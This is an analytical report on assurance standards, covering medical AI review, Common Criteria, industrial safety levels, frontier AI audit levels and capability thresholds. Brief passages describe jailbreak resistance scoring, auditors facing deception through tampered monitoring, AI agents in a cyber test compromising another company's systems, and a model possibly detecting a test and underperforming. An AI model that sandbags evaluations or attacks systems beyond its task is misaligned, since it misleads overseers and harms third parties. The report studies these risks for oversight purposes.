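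These standards address faults that an accuracy trial would probably miss. Suppose a bug occasionally attaches one patient's result to another patient's record. If none of the 819 people in a trial had a mix-up, the rule of three would show only that the rate is probably below 3/819, or 0.37%. There could still be up to 370 mix-ups a year among 100,000 patients. A developer is more likely to catch the bug by listing it as a hazard and testing the code that matches images to records. FDA's review of IDx-DR accordingly covered a hazard analysis, software requirements, the links between requirements and tests, and a list of unresolved bugs.

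The process file couldn't have replaced the trial, though, and PIP's record of passing quality audits shows the risk of relying on such files alone.

### Updates with pass marks agreed in advance

A test result applies only to the version the maker tested. IDx-DR's maker needed a new clearance when it updated the software to version 2.3. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, sensitivity rose from 87.4% to 87.7% and specificity from 89.5% to 90.1%. The new version gave a result for slightly fewer people.

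A law of December 2022 offers a shortcut called a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes future updates in its original application, and FDA reviews them along with the product. The guidance in force is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which isn't binding. FDA had issued an earlier final version in December 2024, which divides a plan into three parts:

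1. A description of each planned change and the performance it should achieve.
2. A protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks.

If an update isn't in the plan or can't meet the plan's criteria, the maker has to file a new application, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

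Skin-lesion software is one of the guidance's example scenarios. With invented numbers, a plan for the mole tool might allow retraining on new photographs, provided that the new version finds at least 95% of melanomas, leaves at least 80% of harmless lesions unflagged, and doesn't get more than two percentage points worse for any skin type. A version that found 96% of melanomas overall but fell from 94% to 89% on dark skin could not be released under this plan.

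Caption Guidance was an early device with such a plan. FDA authorised it in February 2020, before the law existed. It uses AI to coach nurses and other staff through taking ultrasound pictures of the heart. FDA has since created a device class with the plan in its name, for software that takes measurements from medical scans. The eCFR lists it as *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan*.

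As in the draft European standard on AI risk management, the company proposes its own criteria, but here FDA reviews them before the company can rely on them.

Repeated testing can still weaken the criteria. Suppose a maker trains 20 candidate versions, none good enough, and each has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Reusing one test set is also a problem because developers gradually learn what works on it. A plan should therefore limit the number of attempts and provide for fresh test data.

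Small declines can also add up. If each version is allowed to be two points worse than the last, five updates can lower performance by ten points. Comparing every version with the one that FDA reviewed prevents this. The law similarly requires competitors to compare their products with the version that existed before any changes under the plan.

### Does the result hold after clearance?

Software often performs worse outside the laboratory. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had found 97% of cases on a laboratory dataset, ten percentage points more than IDx-DR found in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to a stricter reference standard, less skilled photographers and a less selected group of patients. FDA required a trial in ordinary clinics, which revealed the drop before the software was sold.

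Tests in other places give mixed results:

- Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) ran seven retinopathy systems on images from nearly 24,000 US veterans in Seattle and Atlanta. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. Not all seven had FDA clearance, so this is evidence about the field more than about cleared products.
- Bhaskaranand, Ramachandra and colleagues (2019), in *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System*, ran a system called EyeArt on past images from 101,710 consecutive visits to 404 US clinics. It found 91.3% of the cases that human graders had found. Several of the researchers worked for EyeArt's maker, and FDA cleared the product only the next year.
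- *Real-world artificial intelligence-based opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy* tested another system at Australian diabetes and Indigenous health clinics. It found 31 of 32 cases, but human graders couldn't grade the images of 33 of the 236 patients. In the worst case for those patients, sensitivity was 85.9%.

More recent work hasn't filled the gap. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of AEYE-DS in over 1,200 patients, but these are pivotal trials, which makers run to obtain clearance. A 2026 review, *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, notes that most studies of such systems measure diagnostic accuracy rather than patient outcomes. Evidence on drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as patients or equipment change, is especially scarce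 for cleared retinopathy systems.

One reason is that clinics don't see the cases the software misses. A specialist examines the patients it flags and discovers any false alarms, but the patients it clears go home. Sensitivity could fall for years without anyone noticing, and the special controls don't require makers to measure it again after the product goes on sale.

Examining a random sample of the people whom the software cleared would help detect a drop in sensitivity. In the IDx-DR trial, 25 of the 581 people it cleared (4.3%) had the disease. At that rate, if a specialist examined 500 such people each year, about 22 would have it. If sensitivity had dropped to 75%, about 41 would, a large enough difference to notice. The maker of IDx-DR reports that over 1,000 clinics use it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, so the cost per clinic would be small.

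### Generative models without an answer key

Sensitivity and specificity can only be measured on a fixed question with a known answer. A chatbot that discusses a patient's symptoms has no fixed question or known answer, since many replies can be acceptable and a correct reply can still leave out the most important warning.

Developers have tried grading medical AI with a marking scheme instead of an answer key. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, contains 5,000 simulated health conversations. Doctors wrote criteria for each one, such as advising the user to call an ambulance, and a reply gains or loses points according to those criteria. A model can still get a high overall score despite giving a dangerous reply if most of its other replies are good, and the score depends on how many points the doctors assigned to each criterion.

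A model's own score may also be a poor measure of its effect on patients. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what was wrong and what to do. The language models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5%, no better than a control group whose members used whatever sources they liked. Those models date from 2024 and current ones may do better, but the gap arose partly because people left out details or misread the replies.

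Regulators can still set numerical limits on particular errors, such as the share of emergencies in which a chatbot tells the patient to stay at home. The test would have to involve ordinary people typing their own questions, just as the IDx-DR trial had clinic staff with four hours of training operate the camera.

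## How do security and functional safety standards combine process and product requirements?

A maker of medical AI must follow a quality standard and also convince the FDA that its product is accurate. Standards for computer security and industrial safety combine process and product requirements in one scheme and grade them. The grades are easy to misread because some describe the product, some describe the company that built it, and others describe how thoroughly someone checked.

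### The Common Criteria, step by step

The Common Criteria, also published as ISO/IEC 15408, is the main international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as smart cards and operating systems. A company that wants a certificate for a firewall goes through roughly these steps:

1. **Target of evaluation.** The company states which version and configuration the evaluators will examine. It can leave parts of the product out, but under the general part of Common Criteria (2022) nobody should present the evaluation of a part as an evaluation of the whole.
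2. **Protection profile.** Buyers or experts may already have written a list of security requirements for firewalls in general. Using such a profile is often optional.
3. **Security target.** The company writes a similar document for its own firewall. It describes the threats, the assumed surroundings and the requirements that the firewall meets.
4. **Functional requirements.** These state what the firewall does, such as locking an account after several failed logins. Most are design requirements.
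5. **Assurance requirements.** These state what evidence the company supplies and what the evaluators do with it. They include tests of the product and process requirements, such as keeping control of changes to the source code.
6. **Evaluation.** A laboratory does the checking, usually for a fee from the company, and a certification body reviews its work.

Companies usually pick the assurance requirements as a ready-made package called an evaluation assurance level (EAL). Common Criteria (2022) defines seven EALs.

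| Level | Name | What the evaluators examine | Attackers the product must resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | The finished product, its manuals and publicly known flaws | None specified in the summary |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Also a basic design and the developer's own test results | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Also wider test coverage and security at the developer's site | Basic |
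| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Also a more detailed design and part of the implementation, such as source code | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Also the rest of the implementation and a more rigorous design description | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | Also a mathematical model of selected security policies | High |
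| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Also a mathematical description of the design, and a repeat of all the developer's tests | High |

The level mainly grades how thoroughly evaluators check the product. It doesn't specify the product's security features, so an EAL4 firewall isn't necessarily stronger than an EAL2 firewall with stricter requirements. A higher level does require resistance to more capable attackers, as the last column shows, but evaluators test that resistance only for the features listed in the security target and under the assumptions stated there.

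### Windows 2000 gets a certificate

In October 2002 Microsoft obtained an EAL4 certificate for Windows 2000. Bekker (2002) reported in *Windows 2000 Achieves Common Criteria Security Certification* that this took three years and millions of dollars. Microsoft (2002) announced that the certificate covered the broadest set of "real-world scenarios" of any operating system to date.

The requirements came from the National Security Agency's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), which assumes a "non-hostile and well-managed user community". It covers only accidental or casual attempts to get around security, not those by hostile, well-funded attackers. It also assumes that every other computer the system communicates with is under the same management, which rules out connections to the open internet.

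In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Shapiro translated this as "Don't hook this to the Internet". He was a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University and was building a more secure operating system himself. His essay compares an EAL without its profile to a program that reliably paints the screen red when the customer needed black, so evaluators may be right to trust the program even though it does the wrong thing.

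Shapiro also claimed, too strongly, that an EAL4 evaluation doesn't have to examine the software at all. sec-certs' *Microsoft Windows 2000 Professional, Server, and Advanced Server with SP3 and Q326886* lists examining part of the implementation among the evaluation's components. According to the National Information Assurance Partnership's *Common Criteria Evaluation and Validation Scheme Validation Report* (2002), the evaluators ran Microsoft's whole automated test suite on five configurations and added tests of their own. The profile required only EAL3, so Microsoft paid for a deeper check than it needed. Shapiro's better point is that deeper checking adds little when the requirements are weak.

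In August 2003, less than a year after the certificate was issued, the Blaster worm spread across the internet through a flaw in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. Attacks from the open internet were outside the profile, so the worm doesn't prove that the evaluators did a bad job. But many customers connected Windows 2000 to the internet, where they faced attacks that the certificate didn't cover.

In a reply on a personal blog, *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Jarvis (2004) blamed people who overstate what an evaluation level shows about security. Even Shapiro called the scheme itself sound. But misreading wasn't the only complaint. In Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), a product certification director at the security company Symantec admitted that "We're just going through the motions".

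### Set tests and points for attackers

Partly in response to such complaints, the US scheme began moving away from general levels in about 2010. It now evaluates each product against a profile for that type of product, which includes set tests. For example, the profile for network devices requires the tester to present an expired security certificate and check that the device rejects it. In 2014, the countries that recognise each other's product certifications also agreed to do so only up to EAL2, unless the evaluation uses a profile they have developed together.

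The 2022 edition of the Common Criteria makes such tests part of the standard and adds "exact conformance", which prohibits an evaluation from going beyond the scope of the profile. Two laboratories can now compare two routers much more fairly. However, a maker can't get credit for a security feature outside the profile, and if the profile is outdated, the tests are too.

Europe took a different approach with the EUCC, a certification scheme under the EU's Cybersecurity Act that began issuing certificates in 2025. The scheme still uses the Common Criteria, but its certificates have two main levels, "substantial" and "high", according to QIMA's *Common Criteria Assurance Levels*. The levels differ in the vulnerability analysis, in which evaluators look for weaknesses and try to exploit them. "Substantial" covers attacks by people with limited skills and resources, and "high" covers attacks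 by more capable people.

Evaluators estimate an attack's difficulty with points for time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment. Suppose the easiest successful attack on a product takes an expert (6 points) up to two weeks (2 points), with easy access (1 point) and specialised equipment (4 points). Under the general scoring method, the total of 13 is enough for "substantial" but one point short of the lowest grade of "high". If the same attack took up to a month (4 points), the total would be 15 and the product could qualify for "high".

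This is a performance requirement with a pass mark, although the score comes from judgement. If another laboratory rated the slower attacker as proficient (3 points), the total would drop to 12 and the product would not reach "high". Evaluators also have to find the easiest attack before they can score it.

### An industrial controller on two scales

IEC 62443, a family of standards for the security of industrial control systems, has separate scales for the supplier's process and the product. Part 4-1 covers how a supplier designs, tests and updates its products. It defines four maturity levels: ad hoc work (1), documented procedures (2), procedures that staff demonstrably follow (3) and continuous improvement based on measurements (4).

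Part 3-3 uses security levels for whole systems, and Part 4-2 uses them for components. Level 1 protects against accidental or casual misuse, level 2 against deliberate attacks with simple means, level 3 against skilled attackers with moderate resources, and level 4 against highly motivated attackers with extensive resources. The standards use this scale to describe the level a site needs (target), the level the equipment can provide if properly set up (capability), and the level the site has (achieved).

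Suppose a waterworks buys a controller that doses chlorine. This example covers only the security level requirements for identifying the controller's users. Roughly, level 1 requires a login, level 2 requires a separate account for each person, and level 3 adds a second factor, such as a code from a phone.

| Grade | What it describes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maturity level | The supplier's development process | 3 |
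| Capability level of the controller | Separate accounts, but no second factor | 2 |
| Target level | What the waterworks needs, according to its risk assessment | 3 |
| Capability level of the system | The controller behind a gateway that demands a second factor | 3 |
| Achieved level | The plant a year later, when technicians share one password and bypass the gateway | 1 |

The supplier's 3 and the controller's 2 don't conflict, because a supplier can carefully develop a product with modest features. The controller is still suitable for the waterworks because the gateway makes up for what it lacks. The last row matters most to people who drink the water, but no certificate for the controller or its supplier covers it.

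A real assessment has seven categories, including data confidentiality and availability. A product could reach level 3 in six of them and level 1 in the seventh, so a buyer should ask for all seven results.

The security levels are described by the attackers they are meant to resist, but most of their requirements are for features. A controller can have the required second authentication factor and still have a bug that lets anyone skip it. Part 4-2 partly covers this gap by adding a process requirement to the design requirements. Suppliers must develop components under the process in Part 4-1, which includes penetration testing.

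### Failure rates for machines, techniques for software

IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, which concerns systems that have to act correctly to prevent accidents. It grades safety functions, such as shutting a valve when pressure rises, by safety integrity level (SIL).

| Level | Failures per demand, for functions needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent or continuous use |
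|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

If the pressure in a tank becomes dangerous once every ten years and a SIL 3 function fails at most once in 1,000 demands, the tank should burst at most once every 10,000 years on average. Engineers can calculate this rate for hardware because parts wear out at measurable rates and a second valve can take over when the first one sticks.

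Software fails because of mistakes in its design rather than wear, and every copy contains the same mistakes. IEC 61508 therefore has tables that recommend development techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL), instead of setting a separate failure rate for the software to demonstrate. At SIL 4, for example, it highly recommends formal methods, which use mathematics to specify and verify software. A developer must justify omitting a highly recommended technique. The 2010 edition also recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

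One of the techniques is statistical testing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 highly recommends it at SIL 4, although another part of the standard states how difficult it is to demonstrate such high reliability this way.

### A billion hours without a failure

In aviation, the usual target for a catastrophic failure condition is less than 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, show why such a strict target can make sense. If 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years at about 3,300 hours a year, they accumulate roughly 10⁸ hours. A failure condition that just meets the target then has about a 10% chance (10⁸ × 10⁻⁹) of occurring somewhere in the fleet, and an aircraft has many systems that could fail. They also note that the target excludes software faults. For software,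 the aviation standard DO-178C sets objectives for development and verification instead of a failure rate.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for such a rate. They assumed a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or one failure per 10¹⁰ hours on average.

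| Copies on test | Expected wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Developers can rarely afford to test more than ten copies of such a system, according to Butler and Finelli. By the rule of three, demonstrating the rate with 95% confidence would require about three times the testing time shown in the table, with no failures.

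Debugging a program until it reaches the target would take too long, because the last bugs cause failures so rarely. In one set of data, the chance of failure per input dropped from 98% to below 0.1% as programmers removed the first few bugs. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running time.

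Another idea is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and take a vote among the outputs. But experiments found that separately written versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so voting helps much less than it would if the failures were independent.

Systems that make few decisions are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's testing time falls to 1.3 years. This doesn't help with flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second. Even for slower systems, testers still need realistic inputs and a quick way to tell whether each answer is right.

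Evidence about the development process is also weaker than its place in these standards suggests, because track records are short. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, for an observer with no other information, a method that has succeeded on all *n* earlier projects has a (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of succeeding again. That chance is about 92% after ten successes and reaches 99.9% only after 998. They conclude that good test results and a good process together justify more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

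Some software proves extremely reliable in use. Littlewood and Strigini mention Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. Engineers knew this only because many switches had been in use for years, and the network still suffered a large outage in January 1990. A SIL 4 label on software is therefore better evidence of careful work than of a failure rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour.

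### What AI standards could borrow

IEC 62443's separation of process and product requirements would suit AI well. If a developer had a mature process but a model with weak safeguards, a customer would see both. The distinction between capability and achievement matters too, because a company can buy a well-protected model, then connect it to its payment system and switch off the monitoring.

Security levels based on attackers' capabilities would also be useful. In 2024, researchers at RAND proposed five levels for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, against attackers ranging from amateurs to the most capable state operations. A similar scale could cover jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Under the Common Criteria's point system, a jailbreak that a beginner finds in an afternoon with an ordinary account would score zero, while one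 that takes an expert up to a month would score ten. But once the expert posts it online, anyone can copy it, and its score falls to almost zero until the developer blocks it. A grade for jailbreak resistance would therefore need frequent renewal.

The limits on testing are less severe for AI in one respect. Developers can run a model on millions of prompts, so they can often measure failure rates of one in 10,000 or lower. They can't measure the rate of a catastrophe that might happen once in a billion uses, especially if the test prompts don't resemble the situation that would cause it.

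The biggest obstacle is that a general-purpose model has no complete specification. IEC 61508, as quoted by RVS, defines validation as demonstrating that a system "meets in all respects the safety requirements specification". A controller's specification can state that the valve must close within two seconds once the pressure passes 8 bar, but nobody can write an equivalent sentence for every question people might ask a chatbot. "Don't help anyone make a biological weapon" is a sensible requirement, but evaluators would still have to decide whether a detailed answer to a vaccine researcher violates it.

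At the higher Common Criteria levels, evaluators trace each security function from the specification through the design to the source code. They can't do the same for an AI model, even if the developer hands over its weights, because no one can point to the part of the weights that implements a given rule. Standards can still require this tracing for the ordinary software around a model, such as the sandbox, the logs and the controls on who can use which tools. They could then require statistical tests of the model itself for a few specified dangers.

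### Assurance levels for AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for outside audits of frontier developers. The levels grade how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. They differ from developers' capability thresholds, which determine when safeguards are required. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, launched the nonprofit AVERI alongside the paper to promote such audits (Fortune, 2026).

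| Level | What the auditors get | What could still escape them | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Typically a few weeks with one system, plus some internal documents | Deliberate concealment, and abilities that are hard to bring out | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months of access, with interviews, decision records and samples of test logs | Secret training runs, and problems in areas they didn't sample | $1 million or more |
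| AAL-3 | Years of access to all models and any decision | Deception that involves tampered monitoring or hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous monitoring, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors might report that they found no evidence in three weeks that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, they might report that they reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. AAL-4 is for situations such as an agreement between the United States and China, where each side expects the other to cheat.

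Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-1 feasible in January 2026 and expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of that year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

A confidence scale can mislead people the way EAL4 did. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor. An AAL-3 audit could also establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company follows its own weak policy. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own criteria and to assess companies against regulations and industry best practice as well as the companies' own claims. That helps, but two auditors may choose different criteria, and frontier AI has no agreed equivalent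 of a protection profile to show readers what an audit at a given AAL assessed.

The levels also increase depth and breadth together, from AAL-1, which mainly covers one system, to AAL-4, which covers the whole company. Brundage and colleagues have a good reason for this, since a company can show auditors its best-behaved product while using a riskier model internally. But a bank that only wants to know whether one agent stays in its sandbox may need a deep check of a narrow claim, which no level offers. The Common Criteria is better suited to this case because a company can have a small target of evaluation assessed at a high assurance level.

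Another weak point is that the developer can pay its own auditor at the lower levels, as PIP paid TÜV. Brundage and colleagues would require disclosure at AAL-1 and add rules such as cooling-off periods at AAL-2, but would not require another source of payment until AAL-3. AVERI also has possible conflicts of interest. The Decoder reports that its donors include employees of leading AI companies and the AI Underwriting Company, two of whose staff are among the paper's co-authors. An insurer of AI would probably benefit from more audits, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

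Brundage and colleagues also worry that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise" and that there won't be enough qualified auditors. The Common Criteria's history suggests a partial remedy for the first problem. Shapiro insisted on writing the Windows result as "CAPP/EAL4", with the profile's initials before the level. AI auditors could likewise publish a level only alongside the claim they tested, the model version and the attackers that the safeguards withstood.

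## What would capability and risk thresholds in a frontier AI standard look like?

Auditors of frontier developers need specific claims to test, and many of the useful ones concern thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers extra safeguards. A risk threshold is a limit on harm, stated as a likelihood and a severity, such as at most a 1% chance per year of an AI-assisted attack that kills 1,000 people. A developer shouldn't release a model whose risk exceeds this limit even with safeguards in place.

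No published or draft formal standard appears to contain capability or risk thresholds for frontier models. ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 don't limit what a model can do, and prEN 18228 lets the provider set the acceptable level of risk. But companies have written their own thresholds, and some governments have defined the harms that worry them most.

### What the companies have written

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI developers promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each company could choose its own. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the wording that three leading companies had adopted by April 2026. In shortened form, it is:

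| | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.2 (April 2026) | No threshold | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons. Upper: significantly helps expert-backed teams to cause far more damage than COVID-19. | AI progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help, plausibly because of automation. |
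| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: attacks well-protected systems without human guidance. | High: helps novices to create known threats. Critical: helps experts to create highly dangerous new ones, or does all the laboratory work itself. | A new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. |

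OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, and Google's describes how much harm would follow. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level but not Google's threshold, even if both companies assessed it correctly.

Words such as "significantly" also leave a lot of room for interpretation. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes even the lower of its two biology thresholds. It added that "many models already" give the significant help mentioned in the upper threshold, if that threshold is taken literally. Anthropic still concluded that its latest model hadn't crossed the upper threshold, because it followed the threshold's purpose instead of its wording, which it said it would probably revise. A company can interpret its own policy this way, but an outside auditor would find it hard to defend a verdict that contradicts the text.

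### Laws that define a catastrophe

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to manage catastrophic risks. According to Anterola and colleagues, both laws define these as risks that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. This definition is only half of a risk threshold because it sets a severity but no likelihood, so it doesn't settle whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an event each year is acceptable. SB 53 penalises a developer only for breaking its own framework, not for exceeding a limit that applies to all developers.

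The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific about how to set thresholds. Providers of the most capable models can follow it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. A provider that signs up must define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that its model has not yet reached. The provider also writes the criteria for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Code therefore specifies the form of a threshold but leaves the values to providers, much as prEN 18228 does.

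### Working back from a tolerable harm

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, describe how to get from a limit on harm to something a laboratory can test:

1. **Risk tolerance.** Somebody decides how much risk is acceptable. Ideally this is a probability multiplied by a severity. Where severity is hard to quantify, it can be a probability attached to a scenario, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.
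2. **Risk model.** Analysts break the path from the model to the harm into steps and estimate each one.
3. **Key risk indicator.** They choose a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on certain hacking tasks.
4. **Key control indicator.** They choose a measurable sign that the safeguards work, such as the share of attempted misuse they stop.

Fixing any two of the three values (the tolerance and the two indicators) determines the third. Suppose, with invented numbers, that society tolerates $1 billion a year in extra damage from AI-assisted hacking. Judging by its test score, one model would add $20 billion if anyone could use it without safeguards, so the safeguards have to prevent 95% of that. If the next model would add $50 billion, they have to prevent 98%. A developer whose safeguards can prevent at most 95% of the damage can release the first model but not the second. Campos and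 colleagues would have that developer pause development until its safeguards improve.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, but rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a particular model. An error in the risk estimate would then be less likely to decide a release by itself, although it could still lead a company to set a capability threshold too high or too low.

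### A ransomware calculation

Anterola and colleagues try to turn the companies' different wordings into common thresholds. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they start from expected harm:

expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

They then compare the harm with and without AI. Their starting point for cybercrime is an outside estimate that it costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten kinds of crime. One is ransomware against large companies, where criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment:

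Without AI: 50,000 × 0.5 × $4 million = $100 billion

Added by AI: 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion

The second line assumes that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would lead to 10% more attempts. The 0.6 comes from tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, in which Mythos Preview completed an attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 runs.

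The result depends heavily on the success rate, and success in a simulation is a rough guide to success against real companies. Anterola and colleagues also estimate the rate by multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack. This gives 0.084, about a seventh as high, and AI would then add only about $1.7 billion. They report the conflict but don't resolve it. The original calculation could also be too low, because it counts only the extra attempts. If existing criminals also began to succeed 60% of the time instead of 50%, the total would be 55,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $132 billion, and AI would have added $32 billion.

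Across all ten kinds of crime, the estimate for unrestricted public access is $67.9 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues then adjust this estimate for who can use the model.

| Who can use the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, who can also download and modify it | $135.8 billion |
| Any customer | $67.9 billion |
| Any customer, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.32 billion |
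| The developer's own staff | Less than $0.01 billion |

The paper compares these figures with a limit of $1 billion, taken from SB 53. To meet that limit, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access (1 ÷ 67.9). The comparison is loose, since the law concerns a single incident and most of the $67.9 billion comes from huge numbers of small crimes such as phishing. The estimate also ignores the help AI gives to defenders, but even if defensive AI cancelled three quarters of the harm from the simpler crimes, about $30.7 billion would remain.

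The adjustments for access are the weakest part. Anterola and colleagues call them their own priors, meaning assumptions without data behind them, and present the 1.5% as a target for auditors to check. The last row looks particularly optimistic, because it covers leaks and misuse by staff but not harm that a model causes by itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions an incident in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without any customer misusing them.

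### One success is enough

Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger for cyber risk that doesn't depend on these sums. A model would need stronger safeguards if it completes the simulated network even once, given a fixed computing budget and fixed software around it. They argue that going from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding is a real change in ability, and that a threshold at zero is harder to dispute than one at 5%, for example. Higher triggers would cover finding unknown flaws and attacking better-protected networks.

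This choice is practical, but it means the test threshold no longer follows from the harm limit. In the paper's model, an AI that never completes the network still adds about $49.9 billion in harm a year through simpler crimes. If $1 billion were really the limit, public access to such an AI would already be unacceptable.

The wording also has a statistical problem. The proposal requires the lower end of an exact confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. This is meant to keep one lucky run from deciding the result, but a single success always meets the requirement. A model that succeeds 5% of the time also has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of failing ten runs in a row and avoiding the trigger. A standard would have to specify the number of runs, and ten is too few.

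Under the proposal, a common trigger would still have required both OpenAI and Anthropic to act in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the network in 2 of 10 runs, and OpenAI rated the model High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it three times as often, but no cyber threshold in Anthropic's policy applied to the model.

### No figure for biology

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula but don't arrive at a number. Cybercrime happens every day, so analysts can correct a bad estimate when new data come in. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that all three parts of the formula are hypothetical. Experts can refine their guesses but can't check them against outcomes.

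The tests also have gaps. A test used as a trigger should still be hard for the best models, have been validated by other organisations, and cover the whole path to harm. No biology test meets all three conditions. Models already get near-perfect scores on some tests of written knowledge, but few tests cover the hands-on work that has been the main obstacle to causing harm. Higher scores on written tests may therefore reflect little increase in real risk, although laboratory automation could make that less true.

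Anthropic has run trials that come closer to the whole task, comparing experts who had its models' help with experts who didn't. Scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just short of the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and reported without confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be due to chance. The model may also have detected the test and performed below its ability.

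Anterola and colleagues describe what a future trigger would need, including expert estimates for the practical stages, but they don't propose one for use today. That seems right because nobody could have justified a precise number, even though it would have given auditors something to check.

### A speed limit for AI research

Automated AI research doesn't lead to one particular harm, so expected harm isn't a useful measure. Anterola and colleagues instead set their threshold at AI progress that is at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months.

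They get there by comparing Anthropic's threshold with OpenAI's. Anthropic's amounts to doubling the speed for a year, and OpenAI's to five times the speed for "several months", which they take to mean three. The progress gained beyond the usual trend is the same:

Anthropic: (2 − 1) × 12 months = 12 months

OpenAI: (5 − 1) × 3 months = 12 months

Progress is measured with an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's best score on its own version of the index rose from 145 to 161 in the 134 days before Mythos Preview, a rate of 43.6 points a year. The rate between two earlier Claude models was 16.4 points a year, so progress was about 2.7 times as fast as before, well short of five times.

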